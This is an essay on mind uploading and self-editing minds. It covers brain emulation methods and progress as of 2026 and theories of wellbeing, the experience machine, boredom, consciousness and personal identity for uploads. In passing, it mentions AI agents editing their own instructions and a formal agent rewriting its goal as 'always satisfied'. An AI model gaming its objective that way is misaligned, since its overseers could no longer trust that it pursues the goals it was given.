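# Mind uploading, self-modification and the values to settle beforehand

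## What are mind uploading and self-modification, and how close are they?

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The usual plan is whole brain emulation, in which software reproduces a brain's behaviour by implementing the same internal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. An upload is a mind that runs as an emulation of a particular person's brain. No upload exists, and nobody has yet faithfully emulated any other animal's brain.

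Self-modification is a deliberate change that an agent makes to its own abilities, feelings, goals or way of deciding. People already do a little of it with coffee, antidepressants, therapy and practice. But brains are hard to reach and slow to change, so most of what someone wants comes from genes, upbringing and circumstance. An upload would be a file, so it would be easy to alter. Many questions about how to live don't come up now because tiredness, ageing and inborn temperament limit what people can choose. An upload could in principle remove these limits, and it would have to decide whether to do so using wants that it could also edit. This raises the question of which values a person should settle before the editing starts.

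### From a brain to a running program

Plans for uploading usually begin with a dead brain, because no known method can image a living one in enough detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a pipeline with six steps.

1. Technicians preserve the brain by fixing its tissue with chemicals. The detail that has to survive is tiny. Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist in MIRI's *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a foundation that assessed preservation methods by how well they kept neural circuitry at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre.
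2. They cut the brain into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a polymer until a light microscope can resolve the same structures.
3. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron through them, marking the synapses where one cell signals to another. People then correct its mistakes. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
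4. Modellers add the properties of the cells, since a wiring diagram leaves out how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Some of this can come from molecular labels in the dead tissue. The rest has to come from recordings of living brains, or from a general rule for inferring function from structure, which nobody has found.
5. A computer runs the model, updating the equations for every neuron over and over. The simplest equations add up a neuron's inputs and make it fire at a threshold. More detailed ones track the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane.
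6. Programmers connect the model to a body, real or virtual, so that the senses feed the model and its output moves the body, which changes what the senses pick up next.

This method, called scan-and-copy, destroys the original brain and starts a new process somewhere else. The hypothetical alternative is gradual replacement, in which artificial devices replace neurons a few at a time, each doing what its neuron did, while the person stays awake. It appeals to people who suspect that a copy would be a different person. It looks harder to engineer, because it requires the same knowledge of what each neuron does, plus a way to fit some 86 billion devices into a living head. The forecasts and prices below all concern scanning.

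### What counts as an emulation

A convincing imitation of someone would not be an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing those same causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

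The distinction needs criteria before anyone can apply it. On the report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), a "minimal brain emulation" must

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without modelling its branches;
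- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

The website counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 95% of the neurons, while the report itself requires 90%. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate emulation, and its accuracy still has to be measured.

Plasticity, the way activity changes the connections between neurons, is not on that list. A model with frozen synapses could therefore pass and still be unable to learn anything. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, sets a stricter standard in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, where he argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and some non-neuronal cells. For uploading, the stricter standard seems right. Someone who could form no new memories could hardly think a decision over for a week, and a decision about whether to rewrite one's own desires probably deserves at least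 a week's thought.

### What a mind could do as software, and to itself

If the procedure worked, the upload would be a computer program. An operator could pause it and resume it a century later with no gap in its experience, or run it faster than a biological brain on good enough hardware. A saved backup could replace it after an accident. Copying the file would create two minds with the same past, which would diverge as each formed its own memories. Anyone with access could also edit the upload, but to remove a fear of heights, for example, they would need to know which synapses hold it.

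The possible edits differ in how deep they go. Some change abilities, for example by enlarging working memory or adding fluent Portuguese. Some change mood, for instance by raising the level of cheerfulness that a mind returns to after good or bad news. Others change desires, such as by removing a craving for cigarettes or adding a passion for chess. Edits to the decision rule change how a mind turns desires and beliefs into choices, including how much risk it accepts and whether it keeps a promise that no longer benefits it.

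Edits to ability and mood look safer than edits to desire or the decision rule because they seem not to change the person who will judge whether the edit was a good idea. In practice, these kinds of edits will overlap. Someone who never feels lonely again may stop wanting visitors, even though no one edited that desire. Software that alters its own goals is no longer purely hypothetical, since some AI agents can already edit their own instructions.

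Philosophers distinguish between things we want for what they lead to, which have instrumental value, and things we want for their own sake, which have final value. The distinction helps show what an edit puts at risk. Suppose a man cooks every Sunday because he wants his grown-up children round his table. Cooking has instrumental value for him, and having his children there has final value. He might well accept an edit that made him indifferent to cooking, since he could order food instead. But an edit that made him indifferent to his children would take away one of his final values, even if he felt wonderful afterwards and had no complaints.

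He could easily put the line in the wrong place, though. After thirty years he may have come to love the cooking too, and he might learn this only by losing it. He could protect himself with a value specification, an advance statement of what a change must preserve or aim at, or of how someone should find that out. His could be as simple as "I must still want them here". Or it could name a procedure, such as having his sister spend a month with the edited version and then decide whether the edit stays.

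### Where the science stands in late 2026

None of this is imminent for people. Progress depends on recording what neurons do and mapping how they connect, and both are much harder in larger brains. The table shows progress in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, most of it as of late 2025.

| Species | Neurons | Largest recording of single neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
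| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% of the nervous system | about ten complete maps |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | images of the whole brain, with tracing unfinished |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands of neurons | complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million neurons | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
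| Human | about 86 billion | very small areas, in clinical settings | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The recordings have limits that the percentages don't reflect. They last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head clamped, and the methods with the widest coverage are too slow to detect individual firings in many types of neuron.

The worm is the sceptics' favourite case, as Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Its wiring diagram dates from 1986, and there is still no convincing digital worm. Schons answers that the worm is hard to record because its head whips about and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. In freely moving worms, researchers have recorded less than a third of the neurons. That is a fair reply to the claim that failure with 300 neurons rules out success with more, but four decades of studying the wiring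 diagram have still not been enough to produce a convincing emulation.

Wiring maps of brains, called connectomes, have become far cheaper to make. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. A summary sheet issued with their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 by 2030. Mammal neurons currently cost more to map because they are bigger and more branched, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Schons calculates that $1 billion would pay for a whole mouse connectome at $10 per neuron, but a human one would require the cost to fall to one cent per neuron.

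Researchers have come closest to combining a brain map, a brain simulation and a body in the fruit fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom dust off itself and then eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain is an existing model of about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million synapses, built from the connectome of a female fly, and the body is an existing physics model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program sends sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands towards the body, and passes those commands to controllers that engineers had already trained to move the body like a fly's.

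So the brain model works rather like a driver with a steering wheel and a couple of pedals. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. By Eon's own account the simulated vision is "somewhat decorative" at present, and plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The virtual fly can't learn that a place is dangerous or remember where it last ate. Eon's team also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour. (Philip Shiu, who worked on it, is one of the authors of the *State of Brain Emulation* report and holds equity in the company.)

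In September, MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced the publication of a better map, which covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took 44 person-years of work. It includes the brain, the nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord) and the intact neck connecting them, so researchers can follow a signal from eye to leg. Within days people were posting videos of the "uploaded" fly playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the demonstrations for which the code was available. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations had no working loop from sensation to movement. One had overlearned a single music track. Mineault also points out that even the serious models involve a lot of guesswork. For example,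 the brain model behind Eon's fly gives every neuron identical settings and scales all the connections by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error.

In the male map, just under 5% of the brain's neurons are found only in males or differ in form between the sexes. They cluster in regions that handle decisions, where they route the same sights and smells into different behaviour. This bears on self-modification because large differences in what an animal pursues may depend on rather few cells. It is only weak evidence about humans, since wiring is much the same from fly to fly, whereas learning shapes a mammal's cortex much more.

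Simulations of the whole human brain have so far left out detail to reach that size. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model of the human brain with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It took about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, which is 1/120 of natural speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

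Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten research campaigns that combine MRI, precise to about a millimetre, with magnetic recordings precise to a millisecond, to build an AI model that predicts how a human brain will respond. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the privately funded team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The cubic millimetre of human cortex in the table held about 16,000 neurons, so each point in such an MRI scan blurs thousands of cells together. The Stanford group hopes that training on both kinds of recording will yield finer detail than either provides, but even then the "digital twin" would be a simulation in the sense above rather than an upload.

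### How long it might take

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a fish larva in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both could cost up to ten times as much, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, gave similar figures in May 2026, but one of its investigators is an author of the report, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Sandberg (2014) used a different method in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combining guesses about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

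There are two reasons to expect an actual upload later than the forecast date. First, the forecast depends on prices continuing to fall. Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. Second, the forecast is for a generic human brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many people to cover everything, so the result would not have any particular person's memories. Schons treats transferring a specific person as a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.

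AI could bring all of this forward, and it has already greatly reduced the human proofreading that brain mapping requires. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole project might take five years and about $100 million. Much of the difference comes from PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts the proofreading about eightyfold.

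Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole pipeline. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. This is a good argument against expecting uploads as soon as AI is clever enough to design them, but a less persuasive one for a date as late as the late 2040s. The present schedule is long in large part because money and experts are scarce and analysis is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI systems that could plan the experiments and run the laboratories would relieve most of these shortages at once.

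People or robots would still have to do the physical work of building thousands of microscopes, preparing the tissue and testing the whole procedure on animals. Skipping the tests would be reckless because scanning destroys the brain. If the team later found that it had failed to record a molecule that mattered, the person would be gone. Even with unlimited money and expertise, these steps seem likely to take at least a year, and probably several.

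## What makes life good for a mind that can change what it wants?

Few people have to decide how long to live or how cheerful to be, because ageing settles the first question and temperament largely settles the second. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) listed limits of this kind: a lifespan of seven or eight decades, a usual level of happiness that seems to be largely genetic, and, for many people, willpower too weak to lose weight or stop smoking. Scarcity settles much of the rest, because people who must work to pay the rent don't have to decide what to do with their weekdays.

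Most of these limits are unwelcome, but each one also spares us a decision. An upload that didn't age, could set its own mood and lived in a society rich enough to keep it running would have to decide whether to live for eighty years or eight thousand, and whether to grieve when a friend leaves. It would have to make those decisions based on its final values, because they would no longer be settled by necessity. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape.

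This argument assumes that the limits would disappear. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) doubts this in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*. Some goods are positional, such as coming first in a contest, and no technology can give them to everyone. Energy is finite too. Once some lineage of minds copies itself faster than its members die, it will grow until it runs short of resources, and even minds with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with it. His case is persuasive about land and energy but less so about ageing and temperament, because an upload needs no extra territory to stay young or improve its mood. Competition might make some moods a disadvantage, but the upload would still have to choose among the rest.

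### Value without necessity

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the extreme case in which people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well, and asks what the point of human existence would then be. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose.

Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls losing one's job shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy is more severe because it would also reach leisure and self-improvement. Going to the gym would achieve nothing if tiny machines could exercise the body overnight, and neither would studying if an AI could write the knowledge straight into the brain. Parents might be dispensable too. A passage from Bostrom's book, included in Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, suggests that a machine could bring up children so well that parents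 who insisted on doing it themselves would harm them slightly.

People in this world would also have what Bostrom calls "autopotency". According to *New Book Summary*, a newsletter from the site ToSummarise, this means the ability to modify oneself and one's internal states. Bostrom has five candidates for what could still make such a life good:

1. **Pleasure.** Bostrom thinks people dismiss this too quickly, and that it may turn out to matter more than anything else.
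2. **Experience texture.** Pleasure can come with rich mental content, as when someone enjoys understanding a proof or looking at a landscape.
3. **Activity for its own sake.** Games, art and friendship don't need a further purpose.
4. **Artificial purpose.** A person can adopt an arbitrary goal and make the rules part of it. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but then they wouldn't be playing golf.
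5. **Purposes that come from other people.** If a bride wants her brother to write his own wedding speech, a better one from a machine won't do.

He also expects "quiet" values, such as honouring one's ancestors, to become easier to notice once urgent values no longer draw attention away from them.

Artificial purpose seems unreliable for a mind that can edit itself. A golfer who is losing on the seventeenth hole could delete her wish to win, or her objection to cheating. Bostrom noted in 2005 that nobody can have both the power to break any habit easily and habits that are hard to break. So a self-editing mind can hold itself to a goal only by giving up some control over itself.

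The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, raises the same difficulty using the example of climbing Mount Everest. The climb isn't dangerous if rescue is always available, so a utopian who wants danger needs a zone where no rescue comes. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber is lying in a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. He also thinks some of the purposes people could give each other are gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be miserable unless another climbs the mountain, which would give the climber a real reason to go. Sport might suffer too, if a computer could work out from genes and training exactly how much each weightlifter will lift.

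None of this would trouble a utopian who was happy with tea and novels. But Hammerton complains, fairly, that Bostrom never explains how to weigh such pleasures against the loss of purpose. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Whether bliss would make up for being useless depends on what wellbeing is.

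### Three theories of wellbeing, under editing

Wellbeing is how good a life is for the one who lives it, and philosophers usually sort theories of it into three families. Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for us in itself. Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that we get what we want. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us whether or not we want them. These views mostly agree about human lives, since people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them, but they can disagree about the life of a mind that edits itself.

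Hedonism gives the simplest advice. If only pleasure counts, an upload should turn its pleasure up as far as it safely can and leave it there. Now imagine an upload that has edited itself to feel the same delight whether its daughter telephones or dies, even though it knows which has happened. A hedonist has to accept that the edit was good for this parent. The hedonist can add that we recoil partly because such a parent would be a danger to the daughter, which is separate from the parent's own wellbeing. That explains some of the recoil but probably not all of it, because most of us would not want this edit even if it were certain not to harm the daughter.

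Desire theories face problems sooner. Suppose an upload wants ten things and has four of them. It could act on the world and get three more. It could delete the six desires it hasn't satisfied. Or it could give itself 90 trivial desires that are already satisfied, such as a wish for each of 90 pebbles to stay where it is.

| Choice | Desires satisfied | Desires in total | Share satisfied | Satisfied from the original ten |
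|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 4 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Act on the world | 7 | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Delete the other six | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Add 90 trivial desires | 94 | 100 | 94% | 4 |

Deletion wins on the share satisfied, and the pebbles win on the number satisfied. Acting on the world comes out best only by the original list, although it is the one choice that most people would call improving one's life. (A formal agent that could rewrite its goal as "always satisfied" would face the same temptation in its purest form.)

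One reply from desire theorists is to weight desires by strength. Let each original desire count as 1 and each pebble desire as *w*. Acting on the world adds 3 and the pebbles add 90*w*, so the pebbles add more only if *w* is greater than 1/30. This solves the problem for idle whims. But a mind that can add desires can presumably also choose how strong to make them, and at full strength (*w* = 1) the pebbles add 90.

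Another reply is that satisfying a desire does no positive good and only avoids the harm of frustration. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended a view of this kind. On this view, adding the pebbles doesn't help, because the upload starts with six frustrated desires and still has six afterward, while acting on the world reduces them to three. But deleting desires brings the number to zero, so a mind that wanted nothing would be as well off as any mind could be.

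Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The addict wakes every morning with an intense craving and satisfies it at once from a free lifelong supply. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction improves the addict's life, which hardly anyone believes. Parfit suggested counting only desires about how one's life as a whole should go. An upload probably has a desire of this kind not to fill its mind with pebbles.

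That desire is editable too, so the theory also needs a rule about timing, such as counting the desires that the upload held before the edit. A crude version would protect too much, because it would count satisfying a smoker's craving as good for her even if she would love to be rid of it. A better version would count what she would endorse before the edit if she had good information, including which desires she wants to have. She could then delete the craving but not her wish to see her children. I think this is the best form of desire theory for a self-editing mind, but it is little help to someone who hasn't yet acquired her most important values.

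Objective lists are harder to cheat, since deleting the wish for friends does nothing to make friendlessness good. But philosophers drew up these lists with human lives in mind, and it isn't obvious that the same items suit a mind that never tires or forgets. There is also a worry about alienation. An upload that has edited away all interest in friendship could reasonably ask how friendship can still be good for it. A hybrid theory answers this by requiring both parts, so that a life goes well when someone enjoys or cares about things that are worth caring about. The delighted parent fails this test because death is no cause for delight, and the pebble lover fails because pebbles don't merit the devotion. Editing can even help, for instance by letting an upload that is deaf to music learn to love it. Someone still has to say which things are worth caring about. (All of these theories also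 leave room for minds built to gain far more wellbeing than any human.)

### What people say about the experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists offer people a machine that gives them any experiences they like. A user floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers have taken this as strong evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel.

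People might refuse for other reasons. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) lists those that critics have proposed, including doubts that the machine would work, responsibility for loved ones, and status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and to say whether they would leave. 87% preferred to stay when they were told that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when told they were a millionaire in Monaco.

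De Brigard's scenario still had a status quo, which was now the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove it. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. In the most careful one, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. He must now choose between the two permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Rowland then gave 81 online workers a version in which both lives would be equally happy.

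| Scenario | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, tested by Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard's prison | 24 | 87% |
| Weijers's Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 54.5% |
| Rowland's Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |

Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. Rowland's result does count against hedonism. If only pleasure mattered, the two lives would have been equally good and the answers should have split about evenly. Instead, 73 people chose reality, and only one of them said the choice made no difference. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

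But when two lives are equally happy, even a slight preference for reality is enough to decide between them. So Rowland's figure shows that people value reality, but not how much. The answers to Weijers suggest that many people value it less than a large gain in enjoyment.

Status quo bias probably explains only part of the shift from 16% to 54.5%. In an earlier run, Weijers found that 48% of respondents advised a stranger to plug in when that meant leaving his existing life, against 60% when he had no single existing life to leave, a difference of 12 points. Other changes in the scenario, such as choosing for a stranger and setting his family aside, must account for much of the rest. Weijers also reports experiments by Basil Smith suggesting that De Brigard's reversal exaggerated the bias because of how it treated relationships. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends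 the status quo explanation and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

An upload in a virtual world is not necessarily in Nozick's experience machine. Its friendships are as real as anyone's if its neighbours are other uploads, and it may know that its world is virtual. Self-editing is even less like the machine because it can produce pleasure without any false belief, as it does for the delighted parent, who is in full contact with reality. The surveys are therefore relevant to whether an upload should deceive itself, but they are little help in deciding whether it should change how it feels about the truth.

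### Engineered bliss and the case for difficulty

David Pearce, the philosopher behind BLTC's *Superhappiness*, proposes raising the hedonic set-point, the level that mood drifts back to, while keeping the ups and downs around it. He calls these "gradients of bliss". A setback would still feel worse than a success, so it would still inform and motivate, but even the low points would feel wonderful. He thinks Nozick's machine misrepresents engineered happiness.

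Pearce contrasts this with wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which he considers effective but indiscriminate. He would attach the greatest rewards to the activities that people judge most worthwhile. He notes that the happiest people today tend to have the fullest social lives, while depressed people withdraw. This is some evidence that moderately raising people's mood would not make them recluses, though we can infer little from it about moods far outside the human range. Pearce also mentions mania, in which people feel superb and lose their critical judgement. An upload should take that warning seriously, because an edit that damaged its judgement would also make it less likely to notice the damage.

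In his Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what would be worth doing in a very long future. He objects to futures in which everything just gets easier. If a helper program took over more and more of a computer game, the player would eventually be staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". A climber wants to have climbed the mountain as well as to stand on top of it. Yudkowsky would therefore abolish tedious work to make room for better work, and keep challenges that get harder as the mind facing them gets stronger. Bostrom, in a line Cuthbertson quotes, similarly suggests looking for the best trajectory rather than the best state.

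The two positions are compatible up to a point. Pearce's utopians could play very hard games, with defeat feeling slightly less blissful than victory, and Yudkowsky has nothing against pleasure. The positions differ over a mind that edits itself to love something small. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), an upload called Peer gives himself one consuming passion after another, and at one point has made 162,329 table legs on a lathe. Yudkowsky thinks this is a waste of a mind, since Peer ran out of things to learn about table legs long ago. Bostrom is more tolerant. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier, probably a reference to Peer. Pearce can't easily object either, because Peer has made himself judge table legs worthwhile.

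Yudkowsky judges Peer by the values that people have now, including a taste for challenge that evolution happened to give us and that an upload could remove. Pearce would rather we found out what we are missing before judging such lives. Yudkowsky's approach could lead us to reject something wonderful because it looks odd to us now. Pearce's approach risks accepting a bad life, because a mind that has edited itself to love its condition will approve of that condition whatever it is.

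### Boredom over the centuries

Peer needs an edit to go on enjoying table legs because an ordinary human would tire of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an ordinary human would eventually tire of everything. *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2021) sets out Williams's argument, which uses the example of Elena Makropulos, a woman in an opera who has been 42 for 300 years. Everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

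Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, like the desire for a good dinner tomorrow, assume that a person will be alive. Categorical desires, like the desire to finish a book or to fight an injustice, give a person a reason to stay alive. He argued that a longer life is worth having only if the same person is living it and it offers some hope of satisfying that person's categorical desires. Given enough centuries, one of these conditions must fail, because Elena's old desires will go stale if she keeps them, and if she replaces them, the person who enjoys the future won't be her.

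Critics have attacked both halves of the argument. People's characters change a great deal between youth and old age, and we don't usually conclude that someone else has taken their place. Some desires may never run out, either because nobody can fully satisfy them or because the pleasure can be repeated indefinitely. Whether someone gets bored also seems to depend on what she is like, so it's hard to see how boredom could be inevitable for everyone.

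An upload could change its own character, so it could keep its desires and delete its boredom. Williams allowed that we could imagine boredom away if it were only an unpleasant side effect, but he thought it was closer to perceiving that one's relation to the world has grown poor. If he was right, deleting boredom would remove the warning without fixing the problem. Pearce's version is better than deletion. BLTC describes a future boredom that need not be unpleasant, only less interesting than "spellbound fascination", and that would still move people on to something else. An upload with this kind of boredom would acquire new passions over the centuries, so it would still face Williams's question about identity, but it would have no reason to dread the time in between.

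Mitchell-Yellin thinks Williams was wrong to base the argument on desires, because a person can have a desire and feel that it isn't really hers. He would base it on what she values, meaning what she thinks good, responds to emotionally, sees reason to care for and feels moved to protect. On this view, the main threat to a very long life is that the things she values will disappear from the world. Suppose an upload loves the dialect and gossip of her home town, and after 400 years nobody else speaks that way. She isn't bored, so editing her boredom won't help. She could stop herself missing the place, or fill a simulated town with unconscious puppets that speak the dialect, which would leave her in nearly the same position as someone in Nozick's tank.

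### Whose preferences should judge the change?

If she stopped herself missing the town, she would probably be glad afterwards, but it is hard to know how much that gladness should count. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) made this problem famous with the example of becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it tell you that it's marvellous and that humans can't understand. You can't know what it is like until you try it, and trying it will change what you care about. Paul argues that some real choices, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure.

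An upload could learn more about how a change to its wants would affect its life by editing a copy of itself and asking the copy for a report a year later, if it thought this fair to the copy. The copy could usefully report whether it still saw its friends and finished what it started. But if the edit had given it a passion for chess, the upload would learn little from its report that chess is wonderful, because the edit was meant to make it think so.

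The two sets of preferences can still conflict. Suppose an upload scores its present life at 6 out of 10 and the edited life at 2, but after the edit would score the old life at 3 and the new one at 9. Judging only by the earlier scores would rule out much of growing up, since many ten-year-olds would veto the adults they become. But if only the later scores counted, any edit would be approved as long as it made the upload satisfied enough with the result.

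The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a compromise in which a decision-maker takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves want. Let the later self have weight *w* and the earlier self 1 − *w*. Staying the same then scores 6 − 3*w* and editing scores 2 + 7*w*, so the edit wins if *w* is more than 0.4. But whoever designs the edit can also design the later self's scores. If the scale had no upper limit, an edit that made the later self score the new life highly enough would win at any weight above zero. With a ceiling of 10, the most an edit could do is make the later self score the old life at 0 and the new one at 10, and it would then win only if *w* were more than 2/7. A ceiling and a low weight can therefore block edits that would win by manipulating the later scores, but they also block some changes that the upload would have been right to make.

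Paul suggests choosing instead by whether one wants to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like. That makes some sense for parenthood, but it fits a deliberate edit less well because the upload may already know which preference it is about to install.

Bostrom draws on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis that might do better. On Lewis's account, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. This lets a mind discover values it doesn't yet have, while still judging them by its present dispositions. Perfect acquaintance is difficult, however, because an upload may need to have a passion for chess to know fully what it is like, and by then it is no longer a neutral judge. It could try the passion for a month, then restore its old desires and keep the memories. It would then judge with its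 original desires and some knowledge of the passion, though remembering a passion may convey little of what it was like to have it.

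## What must survive an upload, and how should copies be counted?

The advice in the last section assumed that the upload is the person who was scanned. If it is someone else, its thousand cheerful years don't benefit that person. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks, for anyone considering the procedure, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. Someone with a family might also ask whether the upload will still care about that family. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) suspects that most parents would find losing the wish to protect their children as chilling as losing the ability to protect them.

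### Would the upload be conscious?

Biological theorists of consciousness think that only living tissue can have experiences. If they are right, a perfect emulation would complain of toothache but feel nothing. Functionalists think that anything can have experiences if its parts affect one another in the right ways, whatever the parts are made of.

Chalmers favours functionalism. He imagines a patient who undergoes gradual replacement, one neuron at a time. Because each chip does exactly what its neuron did, her behaviour never changes, and at the end she has no neurons left. Her experience must have done one of three things:

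- It vanished at a single step. Then one neuron, or some part of one, made the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe.
- It faded. Then at some point she saw the sunset in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that it was red, with nothing wrong with her reasoning.
- It stayed throughout. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible.

A critic should challenge the fading case. People with Anton's syndrome are blind from brain damage and insist that they can see, so a mind can be badly wrong about its own experience. But they also walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient functions perfectly. Followers of the philosopher John Searle won't find this difference decisive, because he argued that a man in a room could answer questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word, and that every computer likewise follows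 rules without understanding. Agar compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. That person probably knows about her assistant, but the patient with the chips might never notice that her mind was shrinking.

Chalmers adds that most people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have partly artificial brains. They probably will, but they would do so whether or not those friends and relatives were conscious. His main argument is still a good reason to lean towards functionalism, provided that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. But it can't provide a test, because a conscious upload and an unconscious one would say the same things.

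### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might be someone new. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have your character and your kind of experiences, but you would still object to being killed. Theories of personal identity differ over what else survival requires. Psychological theories require a later person whose memories, intentions and character descend from yours in the right way. Bodily theories require your brain or organism to stay alive. Closest-continuer theories identify you with whichever later being is most closely related to you. On a type-based theory, a person is a pattern that can exist in many places at once, like a novel.

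| Theory | Scan destroys the brain | Scan leaves the original alive | Chips replace neurons over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Survives | Two candidates, so strictly neither | Survives |
| Bodily | Dies | Survives as the original | Probably dies |
| Closest-continuer | Survives as the upload | Survives as the original | Survives |
| Type-based | Survives | Survives as both | Survives |

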